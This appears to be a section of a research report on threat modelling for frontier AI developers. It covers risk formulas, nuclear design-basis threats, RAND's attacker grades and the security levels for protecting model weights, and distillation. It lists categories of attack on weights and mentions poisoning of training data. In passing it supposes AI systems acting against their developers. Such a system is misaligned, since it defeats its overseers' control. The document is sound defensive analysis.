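Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. The 2025 edition of their report also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but they dropped these from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

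Evidence of AI-assisted break-ins is growing. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, malicious actors and state-associated groups are using AI tools to help with cyberattacks. A company can monitor how people use its own service, but not what they do with an open model, whose weights anyone can download and run. Companies can therefore confirm that such attacks happen, but not how many there are.

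Counts of data breaches don't fill this gap by themselves. A total that doesn't separate out the breaches in which attackers used AI can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. And a total of reports rather than victims gives a breach that exposed ten people the same weight as one that exposed a million.

Good data is also scarce for fraud, because victims usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the scam message. The same is true of sexual deepfakes, because the people depicted may never find out or may be too ashamed to report them.

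Evidence about harm to chatbot users comes largely from lawsuits whose accusations no court has yet tested. Private suits against OpenAI, for example, allege that ChatGPT fed users' delusions or contributed to suicides.

Even if every allegation were true, the lawsuits would not show how often such harm occurs. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If one in a million of them were seriously harmed each week, that would be at least 700 people. A few dozen lawsuits would be consistent with that rate or a much lower one.

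Incident databases, which collect public reports of harm involving AI, have the same limitation. They can't measure how common a harm is, because the number of entries depends on both the number of incidents and the chance that someone reports each one. Suppose 10,000 incidents happen in one year and 1 per cent of them reach the database, which gives 100 entries. The next year there are 8,000 incidents, but journalists have become interested and 2.5 per cent get in, so the number of entries doubles to 200 even though incidents fell by a fifth. The databases can still establish that a kind of harm happens, and they help a developer recognise a new method of fraud or find earlier cases that resemble its own.

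A database entry also rarely shows what would have happened without AI. Some fraudsters, for example, would have written the same message themselves. To measure how much AI adds to these harms, researchers would need surveys of victims, or bank or police data that record the method as well as the loss. Until they have such data, developers can treat the harms as real, but the number of entries is a poor basis for ranking them.

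### Harms with an attacker and harms without one

The distinction between deliberate harm and faulty design matters mainly because the remedies differ.

The victim of an AI-assisted break-in is usually an organisation other than the AI's developer, so even perfect protection of the developer's weights would not stop the attack. Most of the remedy is ordinary security at the victim organisation. The developer can help by closing accounts that attackers use, but this does not stop attackers who run an open model on their own machines.

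Fraud often involves no break-in, because a convincing message or voice on the phone persuades the victim to make the payment. Banks can delay unusual transfers, and families can agree to ring back on a known number before sending money. These measures are part of public resilience, a society's ability to limit the damage from attacks it can't prevent. They work whether or not the fraudster used an AI model, and regardless of which one.

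The law plays a larger part in dealing with sexual deepfakes, because the people who make and share the images are often within reach of the courts and victims need a way to get the images removed. Developers can train models to refuse requests for such images and can filter the results. This is partly security work, since some users will try hard to get around the refusals.

A chatbot can encourage delusions or give bad medical advice without any attacker being involved, so locks, staff screening and encryption would not prevent these harms. The remedies come from product safety: testing before release, protecting young users, monitoring complaints, and withdrawing versions that do harm. Liability law gives the company a financial reason to take these steps. Job losses are even further from a security team's work, because they can result from AI systems doing exactly what their makers and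 customers want. Governments and employers are responsible for the remedies.

The two kinds of harm can be hard to separate because one chatbot can cause both. If it helps a user plan violence, the user is an attacker and the developer's safeguards have failed against a deliberate threat. But there is no attacker if it fails to discourage a suicide, and the user is the victim. A developer may need a security team for the first case and clinicians for the second.

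The same symptom can also have different causes. A model might give dangerous medical advice because its training was poor, or because someone slipped false information into its training data. The product-safety team would probably see the complaints first, and might keep correcting individual answers while the attacker added more false information. So the product-safety and security teams need an agreed way to pass cases to each other.

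### Baldwin's questions for one developer

Baldwin's definition requires specifying whose security is meant and which values are to be protected. For choosing a policy, he adds how much security is sought, from what threats, by what means, at what cost and over what period. Not every discussion needs all seven specifications, but a comparison of policies needs the means, the costs and the period.

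A hypothetical developer keeps the weights of a frontier model and sells a chatbot to the public. The table gives answers it might write down for three of its problems.

| Question | Theft of the weights | Fraud with the chatbot | Harm to a young user in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security for whom? | The developer, and anyone a thief could attack with the model | People who receive the fraudsters' messages | The user |
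| For which values? | Sole control of the model | Savings, and trust in messages from banks and relatives | Life and health |
| How much? | Criminal groups fail, though the most capable states may succeed | Most fraudsters lose their accounts within a day | The chatbot passes every test for known kinds of dangerous reply |
| From what threats? | Outsiders, and staff who copy files | Criminals with ordinary customer accounts | The chatbot's own replies |
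| By what means? | Access limits, approval by two people, caps on outgoing data | Detection of abusive accounts, warnings to banks | Tests designed with clinicians, age checks, referral to human help |
| At what cost? | Slower research and more expensive buildings | Less privacy for honest customers, some of whom lose accounts by mistake | Some adults can't get harmless answers |
| Over what period? | Until the model is out of date | From the day of release, as methods of fraud change | From before release until the product is withdrawn |

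None of the answers to "how much" security amount to complete safety. Baldwin thought absolute security was unattainable, and he rejected the American general Jacob Devers's claim that a nation that is only half secure is not secure at all. Like Wolfers, he weighed each increase in security against what had to be given up for it. The value of an increase also depends on how much security there already is, just as a glass of water is worth more to someone in a desert than to someone drowning in a lake. If the developer already protects its weights well but has never tested how its chatbot answers suicidal teenagers, spending the next million dollars on those tests would probably do more good than spending it on further protection for the weights.

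The drawbacks also affect different people. Slower research affects the developer itself, but fraud detection reduces its customers' privacy, because the company has to examine conversations to find the fraudsters. A table kept only by the security team could easily leave out this loss of privacy.

Under the rule proposed above, the first two problems go into the threat model because someone causes each of them on purpose. The young user's case goes to the product-safety team, with the referral recorded in the threat model. The case returns to the threat model if an investigation finds that someone tampered with the AI model.

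## Judging a threat: capability, intention and opportunity

Once a developer has decided whose losses count, it must judge how serious each danger is. Analysts usually ask what a possible attacker could do, what it wants to do, and whether it would get the chance. The independent evaluator METR asks similar questions about AI systems themselves, under the headings means, motive and opportunity.

### Capability times intent

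In *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma* (1958), the American political scientist J. David Singer wrote that the threat a government perceives is its estimate of a rival's capability multiplied by its estimate of the rival's intent.

Singer multiplied capability by intent, so the threat is zero whenever either one is zero. British nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, but Washington doesn't plan against them because it judges British intent to be zero. A group that wants to steal a frontier model but has no hackers, money or contacts is no threat either.

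Suppose an analyst rates capability and intent from 0 to 1 and multiplies them to score a threat. A foreign intelligence service with 0.9 for capability and 0.1 for intent scores 0.09, and so does an angry but unskilled hacker with the reverse ratings. But the service could become ten times as threatening in a week if its government changed its mind, while the hacker would need years of practice to do the same.

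Unknown intent is harder to handle. If capability is 0.9 and intent could be anything from 0 to 1, the threat could be anything from 0 to 0.9. An analyst can assume 0.5 for intent and get 0.45, but that number comes from ignorance, and it may be best to find out more before building defenses. Treating unknown intent as zero is worse, because the threat then disappears from the list. Developers often face this problem with their own AI models, since it is easier to test what a model can do than what it would do unobserved.

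Singer also worried that governments would infer intent from capability. If officials take a rival's new weapons as proof of hostility, each weapon raises their estimates of both capability and intent, which is one way a security dilemma can start. The formula also rates the threat from accidents at zero, because nobody intends them, although NIST counts accidents as threats.

### Whether to plan from capabilities or intentions

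Many military planners prefer to judge threats by capabilities alone, because intentions are hard to observe and can change quickly, while a fleet takes years to build. The British diplomat Eyre Crowe argued similarly in a 1907 memorandum that Britain did not have to settle whether Germany was deliberately seeking to dominate Europe, because a Germany with both the strongest army and a great navy would endanger Britain either way.

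A planner who ignores intentions must prepare against every strong actor, including friends. That is expensive and can turn friends into rivals.

Walt used both kinds of evidence in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). His balance-of-threat theory holds that states ally against the most threatening state, which isn't always the strongest. In his theory, how threatening a state is depends on its total resources, how near it is, its ability to attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. After the Second World War, for example, Western European countries allied with the United States, the stronger superpower, against the Soviet Union, which was closer, had a large army in central Europe and seemed more aggressive.

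Walt gave no rule for weighing the four factors against each other, so his theory works better as a checklist than as a method of calculation. For AI, the checklist should replace distance with access, its nearest equivalent, because distance matters little to someone who attacks over a network. A contractor with a password is closer to the weights, in this sense, than a much more powerful foreign army.

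Whether a developer plans a defence around attackers' capabilities or their intentions should depend largely on how long the defence takes to put in place. A data centre is slow to change, so its design should reflect what attackers could do, whatever they intend now. Extra monitoring takes days to arrange, so a developer can add it when there are signs that someone means to attack.

### Opportunity and the risk formula

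Singer's formula takes no account of the defender, so a locked building and an open one face the same threat. Security engineers often use a longer formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Here threat is the probability that someone attempts an attack in a given period, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. CISA's *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)* describes one official example, a seven-step method dated 2006 for the owners of critical infrastructure.

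Suppose a developer puts the chance that a criminal group will try to steal a model this year at 0.4, the chance of success at 0.25 and the loss at $500 million. The risk is 0.4 × 0.25 × $500 million, or $50 million. If better access controls cut the chance of success to 0.05, the risk falls to $10 million, and the controls seem worth up to $40 million a year.

This reasoning works well for floods. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), forecasters may have used such a model for the Thames as early as the nineteenth century, and American models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes rest on extensive data. But attackers, unlike rivers, can adapt to defences. The criminal group might notice the new controls and bribe a contractor instead, with the same 0.25 chance of success as before. The risk would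 then still be $50 million, and the developer would have paid for controls that did not reduce it. For this sort of reason, the National Research Council concluded that the product is "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism.

*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) lists several faults in the formula. It ignores correlations between the three numbers, although an attacker is more likely to strike where success is likely or the damage would be great. The risks it gives for separate targets can't simply be added up. The numbers are subjective and ambiguous, and ranking targets by their scores doesn't show how best to divide a budget. Above all, assigning a fixed probability to an attack ignores an intelligent attacker's ability to change plans in response to defences.

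*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example of how this can lead to a bad decision. An attacker can carry out only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B has a 60 per cent chance, and a successful attack of either kind would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which would save 900,000 of those lives at that target, or protect both lightly, which would save 800,000 at whichever target the attacker hit.

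An attacker who can't tell beforehand whether B would work will presumably choose it, so the defender should spend everything on stopping B. Now suppose the attacker can find out. There is a 60 per cent chance that B would work, and the attacker then uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The table gives the expected number of lives saved in each case.

| Defence | Attacker cannot test B | Attacker can test B first |
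|---|---|---|
| Everything on B | 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 | 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 |
| Split between A and B | 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000 | 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 |

The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which the defender may not know. This matters to AI developers because hackers routinely probe a network before committing to an attack.

An attacker may also learn from the defender's analysis. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender is probably ready for them and the bottom two because they are unlikely to work, and so picks the third. Once such a ranking leaks, it no longer predicts what the attacker will do. A developer that publishes its threat model should expect attackers to read it, although publication can also persuade them that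 an attack isn't worth trying.

Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best reply to each possible defence, then picks the defence that leaves it best off after that reply. When the defender doesn't know what the attacker knows, Brown and Cox suggest considering every attack probability that fits the evidence and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Both methods take more work than multiplying three numbers, and they still need estimates of what attackers want. The simple formula remains a useful reminder to consider all three parts of a risk, but it's much less useful for calculating budget figures.

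In 2010, security advisers at the US Department of Homeland Security objected to a formula that assigned zero risk to an event with almost no reported threat, even if an attack would have been easy and disastrous. A lack of reports can mean that nobody is planning an attack, or that nobody has noticed the planning.

### False alarms and surprises

Governments have made serious mistakes in both directions, even with large intelligence services to help them.

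In the late 1950s, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Politicians spoke of a "missile gap", and Soviet leaders encouraged the idea by boasting. By September 1961, with satellite photographs available, the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union probably could have built many more, but it had decided not to build many of its clumsy first model. Analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, and too many people took that as a forecast.

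American intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq by inferring its capability from its intentions. In October 2002, they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and deceived inspectors in the 1990s, so analysts were confident about his intentions and assumed he had weapons to match. They took the lack of firm evidence as a sign of good concealment. Few gave much weight to the explanation that turned out to be largely right, that he had destroyed the weapons but wanted Iran to go on fearing them.

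Pearl Harbor is the standard example of a surprise attack. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter showed that the United States had plenty of warning signs before the Japanese attack of December 1941, including diplomatic messages that American codebreakers had decoded. But the useful signals were buried in what she called noise, a mass of irrelevant or misleading information, much of which pointed to attacks in Asia. The signals are easy to pick out afterwards, when everyone knows what happened.

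The army commander in Hawaii was most worried about sabotage by people living on the islands, so he had his aircraft parked close together in the open, where a few guards could watch them all. This was a sensible precaution against sabotage, but it made the aircraft easy targets for Japanese bombers.

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) examines why officials make such mistakes. He found that people fit new information into what they already believe and tend to see other governments as more united and calculating than they are, so a foreign agency's blunder can look like part of a plan. In *Deterrence and Perception*, he adds that a threat of punishment can fail if the two sides disagree about how much the punishment would hurt or how likely it is. The American fleet was in Hawaii partly to deter Japan, but Japanese planners saw it as a target.

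Some exaggeration is deliberate, or at least convenient. Scholars call it *threat inflation* when leaders try to create more alarm than a disinterested analyst would think justified. Writing about Iraq in 2004, Chaim Kaufmann argued that democratic debate had failed to correct the government's claims largely because the White House controlled the secret intelligence, so critics could not check it, and because the press and independent experts were too weak a counterweight. Similar conditions exist in AI. A developer may gain from exaggerating a foreign rival's progress if it wants lighter regulation, or from playing down the danger of a model it wants to release. In either case, the company may hold most of the evidence.

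No agency can avoid both kinds of error entirely. One that raises the alarm on weaker evidence will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. Analysts can, however, make their mistakes easier to find. The National Research Council advised them to write down what they assume about an attacker's intent and capabilities, record the views of experts who disagree, and check later how well the assumptions held up. A developer could do the same for a claim such as "no criminal group can defeat our access controls", and review it after every intrusion.

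### The design basis threat

The nuclear industry has a formal procedure for deciding, from uncertain evidence, which attackers a facility's protection must be able to defeat. The written description of those attackers is called a design basis threat. Because it states how many people might attack and with what tools and weapons, engineers can design a fence to stop them, which they could not do if the threat were described only as "terrorism".

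The usual guide is *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, which the International Atomic Energy Agency published in 2021. In outline, its procedure has six parts.

1. **Gather intelligence.** The government decides who is responsible for what, and then intelligence agencies, police, customs officers and plant operators pool what they know. They look at attacks on other kinds of infrastructure, and at abilities that attackers could plausibly have but have not yet shown.
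2. **List the attackers.** Analysts describe each one's motives, numbers, weapons, tools, money, skills, knowledge of the site and willingness to die. The list includes insiders, both those who took a job in order to do harm and those who turned against their employer later. It also includes insiders who help outsiders.
3. **Screen the list.** Analysts identify the targets where an attack could have unacceptable radiological consequences. They may then drop attackers who lack the ability to cause them, or who have neither the motive nor the intention. They record the reason each time.
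4. **Decide.** Officials group the remaining attackers into types and settle how strong each type should be, taking account of costs and of how cautious they want to be. They then fit the description to the particular site.
5. **Assign what lies beyond.** The state takes the main responsibility for attackers above the chosen level, although the operator may still have to help.
6. **Review.** Officials look at the whole assessment again, for example every 12 to 18 months, and sooner if something important changes.

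Several of the rules guard against mistakes described above. Analysts may not drop an attacker because the present guards would stop it, since the operator might later remove those guards if the design basis threat didn't require them. The IAEA also urges caution before dropping a highly capable attacker merely because it seems to lack a motive. If an attacker's capability is high and its intention is unknown, the IAEA considers that a reason to consider a design basis threat even at less dangerous sites. Analysts also should not combine the worst features of every attacker on the list, since there may be no real group that has them all.

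The fourth part is the weak point. The attackers in the document tend to become stronger because of caution and weaker because of cost, so a reader can't tell whether the number of attackers a plant must defeat came from intelligence or from the budget. An AI developer could avoid this by separately describing the strongest attackers it thinks likely and the strongest it has decided to defend against. The difference between the two is the risk it has chosen to accept or leave to someone else.

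The timetable would also need to change. A frontier developer may release several models in 18 months, and each may be more valuable to a thief and more capable of doing harm itself. The IAEA calls for an early review when changes at a site could create new consequences, and a much more capable model is such a change.

### Where the company's duty ends

In 1967, when people worried that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida, the United States separated the duties of reactor owners from those of the state. *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), now part of the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), exempts applicants for a reactor licence from providing measures specifically against attack or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The armed forces are responsible for dealing with such enemies.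 The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts*, in a part of the regulations last revised in 2026, contains the same exemption.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the commission drew a second line, based on what attackers can do, regardless of their identity or nationality. Under NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), licensees must be ready for several groups attacking from different directions, attackers willing to die, help from insiders, vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyberattacks. The upper limit is the largest force that private guards can reasonably be expected to defeat, partly because the law reserves the most powerful weapons for soldiers and police.

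The rule left out attacks from the air. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and others challenged this in court. Public Citizen argued in its brief that the design basis threat should not depend on what a private security force can reasonably handle. This is a strong objection, since terrorists do not limit their plans to what the guards can handle. The commission replied that tighter security at airports and airlines was the best defence against hijacked aircraft. The appeals court accepted the commission's position in 2009, and Courthouse News reports that the judges distinguished "adequate protection" from "absolute protection".

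A limit on the company's duty is therefore reasonable if somebody else actually handles the threats beyond it. Some commenters on the 2007 rule wanted a clear boundary between the company's duties and the government's. The NRC replied that a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable, and that it expected guards to keep fighting a stronger force as best they could until help arrived.

Under the same division, an AI developer would be responsible for stopping criminals, dishonest staff and perhaps ordinary operations by foreign intelligence services. The government would be responsible for defending against the most capable states. This is appealing because no company can match the resources of a major intelligence service, and a rule that companies cannot meet is likely to produce paperwork without improving security.

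But the 1967 exemption would be a poor model. A foreign government that attacked a reactor would be committing an act of war, and fear of retaliation makes that unlikely. Model weights can be stolen secretly in peacetime, and on the realist argument foreign governments have the strongest motive to try. An exemption for "enemies of the United States" could therefore excuse developers from defending against the threat that matters most. It would also be hard to apply, because a security team that finds an intruder in its network often can't tell whether the intruder is a criminal or a spy, and has to respond before it knows.

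The 2007 approach, which sets the limit by capability, fits AI better. But the government could not do its part from a distance. Fighter aircraft can intercept a bomber on its way to a power plant, but a hacker goes straight to the company's own machines. The government would have to help in advance by passing on intelligence, checking staff and testing defences, and it might have to station its own people inside the company. The NRC had reason to resist placing federal guards at reactors, because having them alongside company staff would create two chains of command. A laboratory might have the same problem during an intrusion, when someone has to decide quickly whether to shut down a training run.

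AI systems that act against their developers do not fit this division of responsibility between owner and state. It seems fair for the state to take over when a foreign army is too strong for a reactor's owner to resist, because the owner did not create the army. But a developer creates its model, so if it cannot control the model, the natural conclusion is that it should not build or run it until somebody can. Passing the danger to the government would reward the company for taking on too much.

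A workable rule for AI might therefore limit the company's responsibility according to the attacker's abilities, name the agency responsible for defending against stronger attackers, and require the company to detect and delay even attackers it cannot stop. It would give no exemption for the company's own systems. Unless a named agency has accepted the task, there would still be nobody defending against the strongest attackers.

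### How AI developers describe attackers

AI companies have begun to describe the people who might misuse their models, though far less precisely than the nuclear industry describes its adversaries. For a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) examined the frontier safety policies of twelve developers as they stood on 21 April 2026. These policies set out how companies will test for severe harms and limit them. Zhang collected every description of people who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

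Developers' descriptions of attackers vary widely. The start-up Magic specified a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Amazon referred to a "moderately skilled actor" in cyberattacks and gave undergraduate-level knowledge as an example. Other policies used phrases such as "well-resourced" without giving an amount of money, or referred only to "terrorists". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker in either field. Developers of open models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely published no descriptions, although they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

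Safety tests are hard to interpret when the attacker is described vaguely. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to several AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only an internet search. That is worrying if the likely attacker is a novice, but it is weak evidence of how much the same models would help a trained virologist. Testers must also decide whether a model is dangerous if it succeeds once in five attempts or once in a hundred, which depends on how much time and money the attacker has.

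Zhang proposes that developers describe each attacker by six attributes before they start testing: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has a scale, such as under $1,000 to over $10 million for money and less than a day to more than six months for time. A small extremist cell might score low on money and equipment but high on knowledge and time, a combination that the label "low-resourced" would hide. Two companies that disagree about which attackers to worry about could at least use the scales to see where their views differ.

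All six attributes describe capability, and none describes what the attacker wants. This is reasonable for misuse tests, which assume that someone wants to do harm and measure how far the model would help. For a full threat model, a developer also has to judge who would want to attack and what they would be after. The study covers only people who misuse a model, and leaves out the theft of weights, dishonest staff and threats from the AI system itself.

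These dangers can't be kept entirely separate, however. Google DeepMind argues in its policy that the people who would gain the most help with weapons have low to medium resources, and so are unlikely to be capable of a serious theft of the weights. That may be true, but a more capable group could steal the weights and publish them, giving those people access too.

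## Attack from outside: criminals, competitors and states

Since 2024, AI companies have had a more exact way to describe the people who might steal their models than the vague terms they still use for people who might misuse them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) grades attackers by their resources, lists the ways they could reach a model's weights, and proposes a level of protection to match each grade. Newspapers were still using its scale in December 2026 to report how well companies guard their models.

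### Five grades of attacker

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff at frontier developers. It graded individual operations by their "operational capacity" (OC), so the same intelligence service can appear at several grades.

| Grade | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
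| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

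The budgets don't include what an attacker already has. A syndicate at OC3 starts with its own attack tools, and a state at OC4 or OC5 can also intercept communications and give its hackers legal cover. RAND warns that the cost of breaking into a system, which specialists often use to judge its security, is misleading when the attacker is a state, because a state that has already paid for a tool can use it again for much less. The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

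OC3 also includes insiders, who have less money and skill than the syndicates but already have access. RAND grouped the two because they cost about the same to defend against, although the defences only partly overlap.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND lists 38 attack methods, which it calls vectors, in nine categories. It included most of them because someone has used them successfully in a real attack. It included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought they were likely to appear soon, or because several experts knew of them from unpublished cases.

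| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the software's maker has not found |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Using a backdoor in the login system |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding another, less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
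| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from a machine |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment that the developer buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing someone who works there |

Some of these methods are cheap; a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Many are also independent routes to the weights, so extra spending on defenses against one category doesn't make up for a gap in another.

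The team then scored how feasible each method is for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score roughly reflects the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic security, and whether the attacker would be willing to try, given the cost and risk. Experts commented on draft scores, mostly for a minority of the methods, and then discussed them in workshops. The team discarded claims that known attacks contradicted, and the published scores are its rounded judgements of where opinion centred.

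In its announcement of the report, RAND (2024) gave the example that an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a company's models, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 per cent chance.

A low score is less reassuring if many people try. If ten groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

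The scores are least reliable for the strongest attackers. Experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and many of the national security experts told RAND that the public never learns of most attacks by the best-resourced states. The scores also describe feasibility in 2024, before AI agents were doing much of the work. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools that used to separate state-sponsored operations from individuals. RAND's definitions still apply, because they cover any operation comparable to one by the stated number of people, but a developer can no longer assume that one person with $10,000 is only an OC2 attacker.

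### Five levels of protection

Each of RAND's security levels (SL1 to SL5) describes what a system needs to stop the attacker category with the same number, and each includes the requirements of the levels below it.

SL1 consists mostly of standard commercial products with sensible settings. At SL2, the developer applies the industry's best practices everywhere, keeps weights on servers and off laptops, and guards its data centres. At SL3, the developer gives fewer people access to the weights and has them work through software that is hard to copy from. It also uses two independent layers of security, in case one fails.

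At SL4, the developer no longer relies on software alone for its most important protections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and *confidential computing* protects the weights even while the chips are using them. SL4 has four independent layers of protection. SL5 has eight, along with a completely isolated network for the weights, supervision of everyone who enters, and strict limits on who may supply hardware and software.

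The team generally assigned each defence to the lowest level whose matching attackers could feasibly use the attack it stops. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5 attackers, so a company that has defended itself only against criminals may never have considered them.

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states, and that the missing measures might take about five years to implement. The experts disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

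### Know-how and the draft SL5 standard

Nobody has replaced the five attacker grades, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused them in July 2026 when they extended the scheme from weights to research know-how, with five new security levels for know-how. They list 44 attack methods. The six new ones include drawing an idea out of a researcher in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and exploiting former employees. Their experts rated methods that work through people as highly feasible even for OC1 attackers. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people or computers hold a complete idea. A developer can also choose different levels for the two assets. For example, if it thinks its weights are the likelier target, it can choose level 4 for them and level 2 for its know-how.

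RAND outlined its top security level, SL5, only briefly, but a more detailed standard is being developed. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published the first draft a year later with help from about 100 specialists. In it, Thiergart and colleagues assume an OC5 attacker, with about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. They focus mainly on developers whose AI systems are close to doing AI research on their own, since states would have strong reasons to acquire such systems or to stop a rival from having them. RAND considered only the theft or imitation of weights, whereas the draft also covers research software and aims to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality.

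The draft divides the developer's network in two. The weights stay in enclaves, each inside a single facility, where only tested and cryptographically signed code can run. Researchers and AI models try out new code on a wider network, which has no connection to the outside world but can link several offices and data centres. Two encryption devices from different suppliers protect each link, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Anything too large for the enclave's limit on outgoing data has to travel on encrypted storage devices.

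Inside the enclaves, the AI chips must block their host computers from reading the weights, even if an attacker controls the host. Current chips fall short of this, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host's processor for part of the protection. Staff fall into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Data from outside stays in a separate area until it passes a check for hidden attacks.

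Some of these measures may not work. Thiergart and colleagues write that nobody can yet reliably detect data that a sophisticated attacker has designed to corrupt a model, and that private companies may be unable to vet their staff well enough without government help. They also doubt whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the most capable states. If nobody can, developers may have to stop spreading a single training run across several sites. The draft does not settle how low to set the limit on outgoing data, or whether a company's certification of its own buildings provides much assurance.

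The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. That may be too late for its intended use, since OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank whose chief executive helps lead the effort, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that SL5 will probably not arrive before automated AI research if things continue as they are. According to MATS, an AI safety research programme, the team is now building prototypes of SL5 data centres with frontier developers.

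### What outsiders have done so far

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had counted at least one earlier leak of a leading model, and arguably two, involving Meta and the French company Mistral. But both developers had already shared copies with selected outsiders, so the leaks did not require a break-in.

Reporting since then includes no confirmed theft. The contractors at data-labelling companies who used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without authorisation took no weights, although The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they had access to the company's models for several weeks. The Financial Times published critical security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* notes that its report contained no evidence that Chinese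 hackers had stolen either company's models.

This is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. According to RAND, most intruders as skilled as those states employ go undetected for years, and a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

Distillation is much better documented. The attacker queries the model as a customer would and trains an imitation on the answers, so guards and encryption around the weights don't prevent it. The imitation may be weaker than the original.

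On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

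*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. The technique is common and isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones. Its importance is harder to judge. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The American government and Anthropic both have an interest in the first explanation, because it makes China's progress look less like the work of its own researchers.

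RAND's SL3 includes one partial defence, a limit on how many questions a customer can send from one account. An attacker can get round the limit by opening thousands of accounts, so the developer also has to recognise accounts that are being used together, without cutting off honest customers who use the model heavily.

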